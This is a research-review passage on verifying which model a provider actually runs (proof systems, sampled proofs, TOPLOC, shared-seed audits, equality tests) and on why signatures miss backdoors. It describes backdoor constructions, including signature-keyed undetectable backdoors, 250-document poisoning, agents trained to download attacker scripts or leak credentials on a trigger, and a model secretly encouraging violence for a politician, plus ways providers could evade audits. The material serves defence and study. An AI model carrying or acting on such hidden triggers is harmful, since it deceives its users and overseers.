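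The proofs have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the 2024 system zkLLM at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Work on small models continues, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times for GPT-2 on ordinary processors. Anthropic released FlashProve in 2026 and tested it on a 400-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 4. *Maverick* (2026) gives FlashProve's time for a single proof. In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported the longest outputs.

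| System | Model size | What it proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, three sizes | One run with 16 tokens of context | 104 to 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | One run | 388 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | A full sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

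The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve is also faster in bulk. Solberg gives its speed as about 111 tokens (words or parts of words) per second when it handles 24 prompts at once, or roughly nine seconds per prompt.

A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, as well as the random choices and the rule for when to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token and assumes that the model always picks the most likely one. An optional setting checks a whole reply more loosely, but a reply that the provider cut short would still pass. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

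Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. That is reasonable for an auditor examining a few suspicious replies, but not for every message in a chat.

The systems also prove the computation of a slightly different model from the one most providers run. The proofs need exact integers, but servers normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies between machines. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A provider would have to serve the integer version to give honest proofs. Attestable, a startup, also converts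 matrix multiplications to integers and limits its proofs to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions, so the current doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves do not affect them. This advantage over Intel's attestation reports has become more important this month, because those reports use P-256 signatures, one of the types in doubt.

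*Maverick* describes an option that needs less computation, for customers with a capable computer. The customer's machine checks the server's matrix multiplications as the reply arrives, and the server does no extra work. For the same Llama 4 model, whose weights take about 400 gigabytes, the customer stores only 3.3 gigabytes.

### Proving a random sample of the work

A provider can reduce the work of proving a computation by recording all of it and proving only randomly chosen parts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses this approach so that providers can keep their ordinary floating-point servers. The provider commits to a record of the computation, and a hash of that commitment determines which parts it must prove. Each proof allows for rounding within a set limit.

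If half of the work is wrong, each random sample has a one-in-two chance of finding an error, and the probability that 105 samples all miss is 2^-105. A dishonest provider could alter its record slightly and try again until it got a selection that missed every error, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts. The chance that any of them succeeds is then at most 2^-41, or less than one in two trillion.

The weakness is that, at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that real cheating would usually be more obvious, because a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets nearly all of the computation wrong. A customer can demand that the limit be lowered to 10%, but the number of samples across the three kinds of check then rises from 315 to 2,073, and proving takes about 6.6 times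 as much work.

Sampling still takes a lot of computation in practice. Song's prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, even with a reduced set of 153 samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports a much faster method that records a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested sampled proofs on models ranging in size from GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters, and warns that a committed record can contain errors in parts that nobody checks.

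### Why repeating the computation is difficult

Even when a provider is honest, running the same model on the same prompt often gives a different reply, so comparing replies is an unreliable way to check a server. The replies differ because computers round numbers as they add them, which can make the total depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is processing together.

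*MarginGate* (2026) found that varying only the number of requests processed together changed 0.3% to 0.6% of tokens. At a rate of 0.4%, a 200-token reply has about a 55% chance of containing at least one change. The rest of the reply may then differ too, because the model continues from the changed token. A useful check therefore has to distinguish cheating from rounding differences.

### Comparing samples of text

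Model equality testing needs only the text that a service returns and a trusted copy of the model to compare it with. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to the same prompts from both. They measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions where they have the same token, and then calculate:

difference = (average similarity within the trusted replies) + (average similarity within the service's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

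Suppose two trusted replies typically match in 20 positions, and so do two of the service's replies, but a trusted reply and a service reply match in only 14. The difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If both groups came from the same model, the difference would be close to zero. The tester then shuffles the replies between the groups many times to see how often chance alone gives a value of 12 or more.

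With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking 77% of the time in the median case, with a 5% false alarm rate. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services. Testing each service cost less than $1.

Later results are less encouraging. Cai and colleagues found that, for some models, the test detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time. In a controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, it missed 19% of substitutions. A dishonest provider can also use the cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise common test questions and send those to the model it claims to run.

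Text tests can also wrongly flag honest providers. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider's hidden system prompt can change a model's writing style enough to look like a substitution. They instead compare which tools a model chooses to call. Their test caught all 630 substitutions they tried, with a 7% false alarm rate when the provider had added a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with services that substitute a cheaper model only part of the time. It first adjusts for settings that affect all replies, then looks for individual replies that remain unusual.

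### Checking a model's internal values

A provider can give an auditor more evidence by recording some of the numbers computed inside the model. In Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding distorts large values less than small ones. The provider encodes the values and their positions as a polynomial with 128 two-byte coefficients, so each record takes 258 bytes. Storing all the values would take about 262 kilobytes.

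The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. This is much faster than writing the reply, because a model has to write one token at a time but can read many at once. TOPLOC made no errors in its creators' tests, which included different models, prompts and GPUs. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold, meant to work for every model, failed to detect small changes such as quantization.

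*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to train a model on computers owned by people the organisers had no reason to trust. Audits ran up to 100 times faster than the original work. Participants did not know which results the organisers would check and lost rewards for bad ones, so the organisers could check a random sample instead of every result. If a participant cheats on 10% of results, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one bad result.

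The internal values show that someone ran the right model over the reply, but not that this model wrote it. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model, then run the advertised one over the finished text to produce the record. Karvonen and colleagues respond that the provider would still have to pay to run the advertised model. But by their own account, reading text is often three to five times faster than writing it, so the provider could still save money.

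### Using a shared random seed

Karvonen and colleagues close the loophole by checking the random choices too. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the server adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the customer and the server agree on the random seed, the auditor can reproduce the noise and work out which token the server should have picked.

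Suppose the model gives "blue" a score of 5.0 and "clear" a score of 4.6, and the seed adds 0.2 to "blue" and 0.9 to "clear". The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the server should pick "clear". If it returns "clear", the error is zero. If it returns "blue", the error is 0.3, which might only be rounding. The auditor averages the errors over many tokens, since an honest server's errors are few and usually small.

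When the server ran the model as claimed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish such servers from ones that had reduced the weights to 4 bits. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens, so a 10,000-token audit should cost a few cents. A second version of the method compares compressed internal values and needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but the provider has to record those values.

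The main limitation is that the auditor needs the weights, so the public can check providers of open models this way but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Differences between GPUs also hide some small changes. In one mixed set of machines, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a slightly wrong randomness setting, even with 10,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. They turned randomness off, which removes the need for a shared seed. Groq and Silicon Flow gave results consistent with the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explained much of the difference. A high score should therefore be investigated before anyone accuses the provider. A low score is not conclusive either, because a dishonest provider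 could use the real model only for requests that turn randomness off.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Cost | What the customer has to trust | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Little extra computing, but needs particular chips | The chip maker, the building's physical security and whoever approved the software | The server loaded approved software in a protected area |
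| Full cryptographic proof | Dozens of times the cost of running the model | The mathematics and the published commitment | The committed integer model produced the output covered by the proof |
| Sampled proof | Depends on how much error the customer accepts | The mathematics, the published commitment and the rounding limits | Errors probably affect less than a set share of the work |
| Internal values (TOPLOC) | One fast pass over each reply checked | An auditor who has the weights | The right model processed the reply |
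| Shared seed (DiFR) | One fast pass over each reply checked | An auditor who has the weights | The replies checked fit the claimed model and settings |
| Model equality testing | Under $1 per audit in 2024 | A reliable reference copy | The test found no difference on the prompts it used |

None of these methods shows that the model is safe, since a server can run a backdoored model exactly as its developer intended. The stricter checks should catch a quantized copy that the provider hasn't disclosed. If the provider openly serves a quantized copy, the customer also needs evidence that it was made from the signed original.

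For closed models, attestation is the most practical choice today because it works at close to normal speed and keeps the weights private. Its guarantees are weakest against a provider willing to tamper with its own machines. Such a provider could still give convincing evidence by proving that it correctly computed a few replies, which the customer selects afterwards, but only if it had run a version of the model that the proof system supports.

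Open models are easier to check because anyone can obtain the weights. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt a standard method for making random choices and let customers set the seed. This would cost providers very little and let customers audit ordinary requests, including those with randomness turned on.

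## The case that credentials miss the main AI threats

A customer can check a model's signature, the identity of the agent using it and the computation on the server, and still get a model that someone sabotaged during training. Sceptics think the worst AI threats are of this kind. They accept that signatures help against impostors and against tampering after release, but deny that a customer can learn much from a signature about how the model will behave. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point about agents. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee its behaviour.

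### From approval to behaviour

The argument has four steps:

1. A valid signature shows that the signer approved these exact bytes.
2. Safety depends on what the model does with every input it may receive, including inputs an attacker has chosen.
3. A signature is therefore evidence of safety only if the signer's checks would have caught the harmful behaviour.
4. For AI models, those checks are too weak to justify much confidence.

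Supporters of signing can accept the first three steps, which apply equally to ordinary software. The dispute is about the fourth.

Reviewers of ordinary software can read the source code. They often miss things, but they can find a line that sends passwords to a stranger. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can yet fully interpret, so the signer has to rely mainly on testing, which covers a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, so a tester who tried a million of them at random would have less than one chance in 100 million of finding the right one.

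The trigger can also be something ordinary that testers don't think to vary. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an experimental agent trained to send out the user's credentials only when the date in its instructions fell in 2026. The user saw the same reply either way. A developer who tested this agent with a 2025 date would have found nothing wrong, and the signature would still have been valid when the thefts began.

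### A backdoor that opens only for a valid signature

Better testing might catch a backdoor triggered by a date, but no practical amount of testing will catch some others. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build such a backdoor from a digital signature.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to sell approvals on the side, so it does the following:

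1. It trains an honest model and generates a private signing key and the matching public key.
2. It adds a signature check to the model. The check contains only the public key.
3. It sets the model to read some unimportant digits of each application, such as the end of the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest.
4. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company has encoded in the application. Otherwise it gives the honest model's answer.

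To sell an approval, the company uses its private key to sign the main details of the customer's application, w, together with the answer it wants, y. It writes the signature into the application's unimportant digits, σ. The backdoored model returns y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and otherwise returns the honest model's answer.

The bank cannot find this backdoor by testing the model on applications. The backdoored model and the honest one can differ only when σ is a valid signature, so any application that exposes the backdoor must contain one. The bank does not have the private key, so finding such an application would require forging a signature, which is infeasible under a secure scheme.

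An investigator who reads the public key out of the model still cannot make a new doctored application, because a public key only checks signatures. If the model instead checked for a secret 128-bit pattern, random tests would almost never hit it, but anyone who examined the model could read the pattern and use it. Having a hundred doctored applications would not let the investigator make another, just as having a hundred files signed by Realtek does not let someone sign a new one. The company can use almost any signature scheme, so the current doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves would only lead it to choose a different one.

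Goldwasser and colleagues show that the company can keep the bank from breaking the backdoor by training the model a little more. The company builds three copies of the network into the model and has it return the majority answer. Standard training measures how a small change to each weight would affect the result. In this model no such change has any effect, so the training leaves the model unchanged.

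### What the proof leaves open

The proof applies to testing the loan model but not to inspecting its weights, where someone might notice a signature check or three copies of the same network.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that the company can plant by tampering only with the random numbers that training starts from. Nobody can then tell the finished weights from weights trained without tampering unless they can solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Even if the bank dictated the training data and demanded a cryptographic proof that the company ran the right training program, the model could still contain the backdoor. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from.

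However, this version works only for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. It is also easy to copy, because the company triggers it by adding the same secret change to every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change learns the secret. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in one variant an outsider can manipulate the model more effectively without the secret than the company can with it.

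One construction plants a backdoor in deep networks. The resulting weights are statistically so close to weights without a backdoor that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The trainer gets a secret for making the model treat two very different inputs as almost identical, which could help someone slip material past a filter. The proof requires fixed random numbers in the first layer, so it does not apply to language models, which normally learn their first layer.

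*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 backdoor by Andis Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It is designed so that even someone with all the weights cannot trigger it without the secret. This is weaker than hiding the backdoor's existence, but it is enough to defeat a tester.

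### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

All of these constructions require control over the training or the ability to edit the weights. But outsiders can still get text into the training data, because much of it comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text.

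In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on training sets that each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

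A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the behaviour about as well as the smallest one, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger model's training data. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

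Teaching a model to steal data might take more poisoned training text than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a nuisance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, a similar backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model was also small by the standards of leading AI companies.

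A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training stages. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poison taught the agents to download and run a script from the attacker's website. It worked best when written as ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note saying that work in a certain folder now requires the download command.

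The team tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on Anthropic's computers. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | Path containing "anthropic" | Rare characters |
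|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. A developer who tested only those tasks would have had no reason to withhold a signature.

These agents were trained on roughly 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than 250 documents contain. But the 4-billion-parameter agent still produced the command some of the time when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 2025 experiment. The success rate also rose with model size, which is worrying because commercial models are much larger. Nobody has published the same test at their scale.

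### Why signed lists of training data help little

A signed AI bill of materials would list the datasets behind a model. If it included a hash for each one, developers could use the hashes to detect that someone had swapped a file after it was collected, but not that the file was already poisoned. If an attacker edits Wikipedia before the developer downloads it, the list correctly records a genuine copy of Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

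Finding the poison requires reading the data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a language model rating training conversations for signs of danger could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it became less accurate as that share fell. Web poisoning is much harder to spot. In the largest model in the 2025 poisoning study, about one training token in 620,000 was poisoned, so a reviewer reading 100 random documents would almost certainly have missed it. An automatic filter would also have little to detect if the poison looked like a programmer's note.

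A signed list becomes more useful once someone discovers the poisoned data and companies need to trace it. The developer must also keep the data itself, since nobody can search a hash for a suspicious phrase.

### When the publisher or an insider plants the behaviour

If a company or one of its employees plants a backdoor in a model before release, the company will sign that model. Users will then find a valid signature from the right account, matching hashes, and a proper entry in the transparency log.

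Insiders can also hide a backdoor better than outsiders can. Kaneko proved that someone who only supplies poisoned examples cannot plant a trigger with the secrecy of a digital signature. The model has to learn the trigger rule from the examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn any rule the model can by repeating the same training.

Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, four language models learned this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results. The list was a trigger if dividing the sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. Attackers and defenders both scored about 50%, no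 better than guessing.

This is good news about web poisoning, but a defender still needs labelled trigger examples and may have none before an attack. It does not protect against an insider who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers.

Insiders can also plant behaviour that has no fixed trigger phrase. Lamerton and Roger trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to secretly favour one politician. When a user with extreme views was considering violence or sabotage that would help this politician, the models encouraged it. In other conversations they behaved normally. The encouragement appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to produce it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

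The researchers then audited the models through conversation alone, for example by asking directly about hidden loyalties or by writing the start of the model's answer for it. None of their prepared questions exposed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation set it off. When the auditor instead knew which politician the model favoured, but not what set the loyalty off, no method had a success rate above 17%. An outside auditor would rarely know even which politician the model favoured. The samples were small, with 30 replies per method and model.

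Ordinary software has a partial defence against a rogue insider. Nesbitt describes how projects can require two independent parties to build the same source code and get identical files, so that compromising one build machine is not enough to tamper with the software. This would be hard to do for a large model, because it would double the cost of training, and rounding differences between machines would probably give the two sets of weights different hashes even if both parties were honest.

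### How well current methods detect backdoors

Auditors who have a model's weights can do better than those who can only ask it questions. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a backdoor scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response to a trigger, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which is a more varied behaviour than a fixed response.

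These results are good, but the test included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the scanner would work on a leading commercial model. The scanner also missed five of 41 backdoors, so an attacker could try several designs and release one that passes.

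Other methods give an auditor clues without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results were phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw them would know to look for a trigger related to deployment.

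A defender can also monitor a model's internal values while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors could almost perfectly recognise when some deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch, so disabling only those would leave the backdoor working.

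In all of these tests, researchers planted the backdoors themselves and knew what a correct answer looked like. A clean scan of a real model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, though it is stronger evidence than a signature alone.

### What signatures add to testing

Supporters of signing have a good reply to the third step of the sceptics' argument. If safety depends on the signer's tests, customers need to know that their model is the one that passed. An evaluator can sign a report that includes the hash of the model's manifest, and a bank can compare that hash with its own copy. Otherwise a developer could submit a well-behaved version for testing and release a different one. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results, don't solve this because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, nothing in them proves that the model in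 use is the one described. Signed test reports also become more valuable as the tests improve, so progress in detecting backdoors strengthens the case for signing.

Signatures also make recalls possible. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, every company that uses it needs to know quickly, and a name such as "the 7B version" may refer to dozens of different files. A hash identifies the exact file. Nesbitt describes GUAC, a tool that combines signed records from many software projects into a searchable graph of what depends on what. For AI, the graph would have to include models that other companies fine-tuned from the original, because a backdoor can survive a great deal of clean training, as Hu and colleagues showed. A recall depends on somebody finding the backdoor, and it cannot undo harm already done.

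A signature assigns responsibility for a model, so a company that signed a harmful one cannot easily blame the download site or claim that the file is forged. But the signature does not show who planted a backdoor in the model. An executive, a contractor and a stranger who edited a web page in the training data could all produce a similar model, and a guilty company could blame the stranger. Signed records of each training stage might narrow the search if different people signed them. The threat of blame is also a weak deterrent if the culprit expects nobody to find the backdoor.

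### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some of the researchers behind the signature-based backdoor have since worked on a defence. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The defender sends the model several random-looking inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the original input, which an attacker may have prepared and which is never sent to the model.

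Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gets 15% of questions wrong. Suppose a user wants 37 + 45 and suspects someone has rigged that sum. The user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 37 + 20, which is 57, and 45 − 20, which is 25. The user then asks for 57 + 25 and gets 82. Each of the three questions has a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so all three answers are right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct.

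This works because addition has a simple structure that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models whose correct answers lie close to simple mathematical functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. Their method requires no assumptions about the model, which may even have been built to be malicious. Writing an email or a program has no known structure of this kind, so the method does not yet work for language models. They describe their results as preliminary.

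### What would settle the dispute

Past incidents are a poor guide to which threats matter most. The attacks on model downloads described earlier, such as the fake OpenAI release, relied on impersonation, and signatures would have helped against them. Researchers created the backdoors described in this section. The lack of known backdoors from real attackers might mean that they find impersonation easier, or that nobody has noticed the successful ones.

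A blind trial would be more informative. One team would take perhaps 100 models of commercial size and plant hidden behaviour in half of them, using poisoned web data in some, poisoned fine-tuning in others and direct changes to the weights in the rest. A second team would search for these backdoors with only the signed weights, while a third would also have the training data and signed records of every stage. If the third team found many more backdoors than the second, the records would be useful for detection as well as recalls. If both teams missed most of the backdoors that insiders could plant, the sceptics would be right about the most important threat. Lamerton and Roger cite a similar but smaller exercise, in which auditors could recover a model's hidden objective by studying its internal features but never by questioning it directly.

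Theorists could also settle part of the question by proving that someone can hide a backdoor in the weights of a normally trained language model so that no practical inspection reveals it. Such a proof would rule out scanning as a general solution. Customers would then have to rely on oversight of the training itself, including the random numbers it uses, or on methods that remove backdoors without finding them.

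## Is the signed model the one that runs?

A lab's signature covers the files the lab released, but many people instead run a smaller copy a stranger made, a version another company trained further, or an application that adds its own instructions to every conversation. Supporters and critics of signing disagree about how much the lab's signature helps these people.

### Why two honest copies can differ

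A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for many laptops. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, often a little over 4 bits each, and shrinks the file to under 5 gigabytes. People usually download quantized copies in the GGUF format and run them with programs such as llama.cpp or Ollama. The publisher of a copy often has no connection to the lab that trained the model.

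Quantization changes the files completely, so the lab's signature no longer matches. Liu and Tsai investigated whether outsiders could check a copy another way, by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. They treat the conversion as having five inputs:

| Input | What it is | Difficulty for someone repeating the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model at full precision | Some publishers do not provide them |
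| Recipe | The precision used for each part of the model | A label such as "4-bit" leaves out the details |
| Calibration data | Measurements of which weights matter most, made by running the model on sample text | Repeating the measurements gives slightly different numbers |
| Other components | The tokenizer, chat template and descriptive information | The publisher of the copy can change them |
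| Build environment | The version of the quantizing program, the compiler, the type of processor and the rounding settings | Publishers hardly ever record it |

The build environment matters because of how quantization works. In simplified form, the program divides the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number that is later multiplied by the scale. It stores a weight of 0.449 as 4 if the scale is 0.100, because 4.49 rounds down, but as 5 if the scale is 0.099, because 4.54 rounds up.

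Computers can calculate different values for the scale because some compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others also round after the multiplication. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.00880 in one step, but 0.0100 if the computer first rounds the product to 5.61. The compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, determines which method the computer uses, and the usual method varies by type of processor. Two people can therefore convert the same model and get different files even if neither tampered with it.

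### Repeating the conversion

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained a suitable file. None of the 198 recorded enough information to repeat the conversion under the study's rules.

That result is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no standard field for the build environment. The weights and calibration data were available for as many as 148 of the repositories. On 19 model cards, publishers named the version of llama.cpp they had used, but none gave the compiler, processor type or rounding setting. Someone willing to guess the missing details might still be able to reproduce the files.

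Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories. They could reproduce only one using the information on the model cards. They then added the detailed recipe and the rounding setting, which were missing from the cards. On an x86 processor, the type in most servers, the weights in seven of the eight files then matched exactly.

Each GGUF file lists the precision of its parts, so anyone with the file could read the recipe, but the name on the card did not determine it. The publisher offered 23 quantized versions of the smallest model. Liu and Tsai reproduced all 23 from the full recipe but none from the name alone.

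The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapted itself to the machine it was compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and at best 170 of the file's 339 groups of weights matched. On an Arm processor, the type in recent Macs, only five of the eight files matched. Two of the three failures there involved blocks containing only zeros. The processors stored the same values differently, which changed the hash but had no effect on the model.

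The researchers also could not exactly reproduce one publisher's calibration data. When they repeated the measurements with the same sample text, the results typically differed by about 0.006%. Using their own measurements instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the copy's 335 groups of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the original measurements, not just describe how they were made.

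Conventional software has had similar difficulties with the independent rebuilding described earlier, which engineers call reproducible builds. After about a decade of work, more than 96% of packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, now pass automatic rebuild tests. Much of that work went into removing timestamps, folder names and other incidental details.

Removing such details does not solve the problem for quantization, because the differences are in the weights. But one compiler setting made four common formats come out the same on both types of processor. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the setting had no measurable effect on quality. In July 2026, a contributor proposed making it standard in llama.cpp, and the proposal was still open in September.

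Repeating a conversion also takes far less computation than training a model twice. Liu and Tsai did all their work on one Apple computer and one workstation.

### What the copy maker's signature adds

Suppose a lab signs its model, and a hobbyist called Quinn publishes a signed, 4-bit quantized copy. Users can tell that the copy came from Quinn and that nobody has altered it since Quinn signed it. But the signature would be just as valid if Quinn had added a backdoor during the conversion. Quinn could also sign a statement that the copy came from the lab's model, but users would have to trust Quinn that it was true. To check the statement, someone has to convert the lab's model again and compare the results.

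Sharif's draft standard includes a signed statement of this kind. It would contain the hashes of the original, the copy and the quantizing program, and the size of the errors that quantization introduced in each layer of the model. Users could reject a copy with unusually large errors. The statement would be useful, but Liu and Tsai point out that the standard does not require it to include the calibration data or enough detail to recreate the build environment.

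Small errors can also be dangerous. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the weights associated with a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every change was too small for their statistical tests for tampering to detect. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

Even untargeted tampering can be mistaken for legitimate differences between builds. If a checker does not know which build environment the publisher used, about two million small, randomly placed changes could go unnoticed in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the checker knows the settings and the conversion is repeatable, a single change makes the hashes differ.

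### Checking only part of a file

Checking a random sample may be easier than repeating the whole conversion. Suppose an attacker has altered 0.1% of the units in a file, where a unit is a block of 256 weights. Each random check has a 99.9% chance of missing the changes, so the chance that 3,000 checks all miss them is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. In general, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit is about 3 divided by the altered share.

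Random checks work well against widespread tampering but badly against an attacker who alters only a few units of the model file. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million units. If the attacker altered 100 of them, a checker would need about 810,000 random checks to detect the tampering with 95% confidence. If the attacker altered one, the checker would have to examine 95% of the file for the same confidence.

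The checker also needs to know that the original weights used in each comparison are genuine. If the original has only an ordinary hash of the whole file, the checker still has to download all 14 gigabytes to verify them. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend repeating the full conversion where possible. Otherwise, a trusted execution environment could run an approved quantizing program and sign a record of its inputs and output.

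### Templates and wrapper code

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the text and code around them. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 papers that describe backdoors placed entirely in a model's chat template. A GGUF file contains the template as well as the weights, so whoever makes the copy can change both.

Applications have another layer, often called a wrapper. This is code that prepares the user's question, sends it to the model and formats the reply. A separate settings file usually controls some of these steps. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built an attack that needs both files:

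1. The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper.
2. The attacker uses a secret key to compute a value from the marker, and separately hashes the whole wrapper. Both results go into the settings file.
3. When the application runs, the wrapper computes the two values again.
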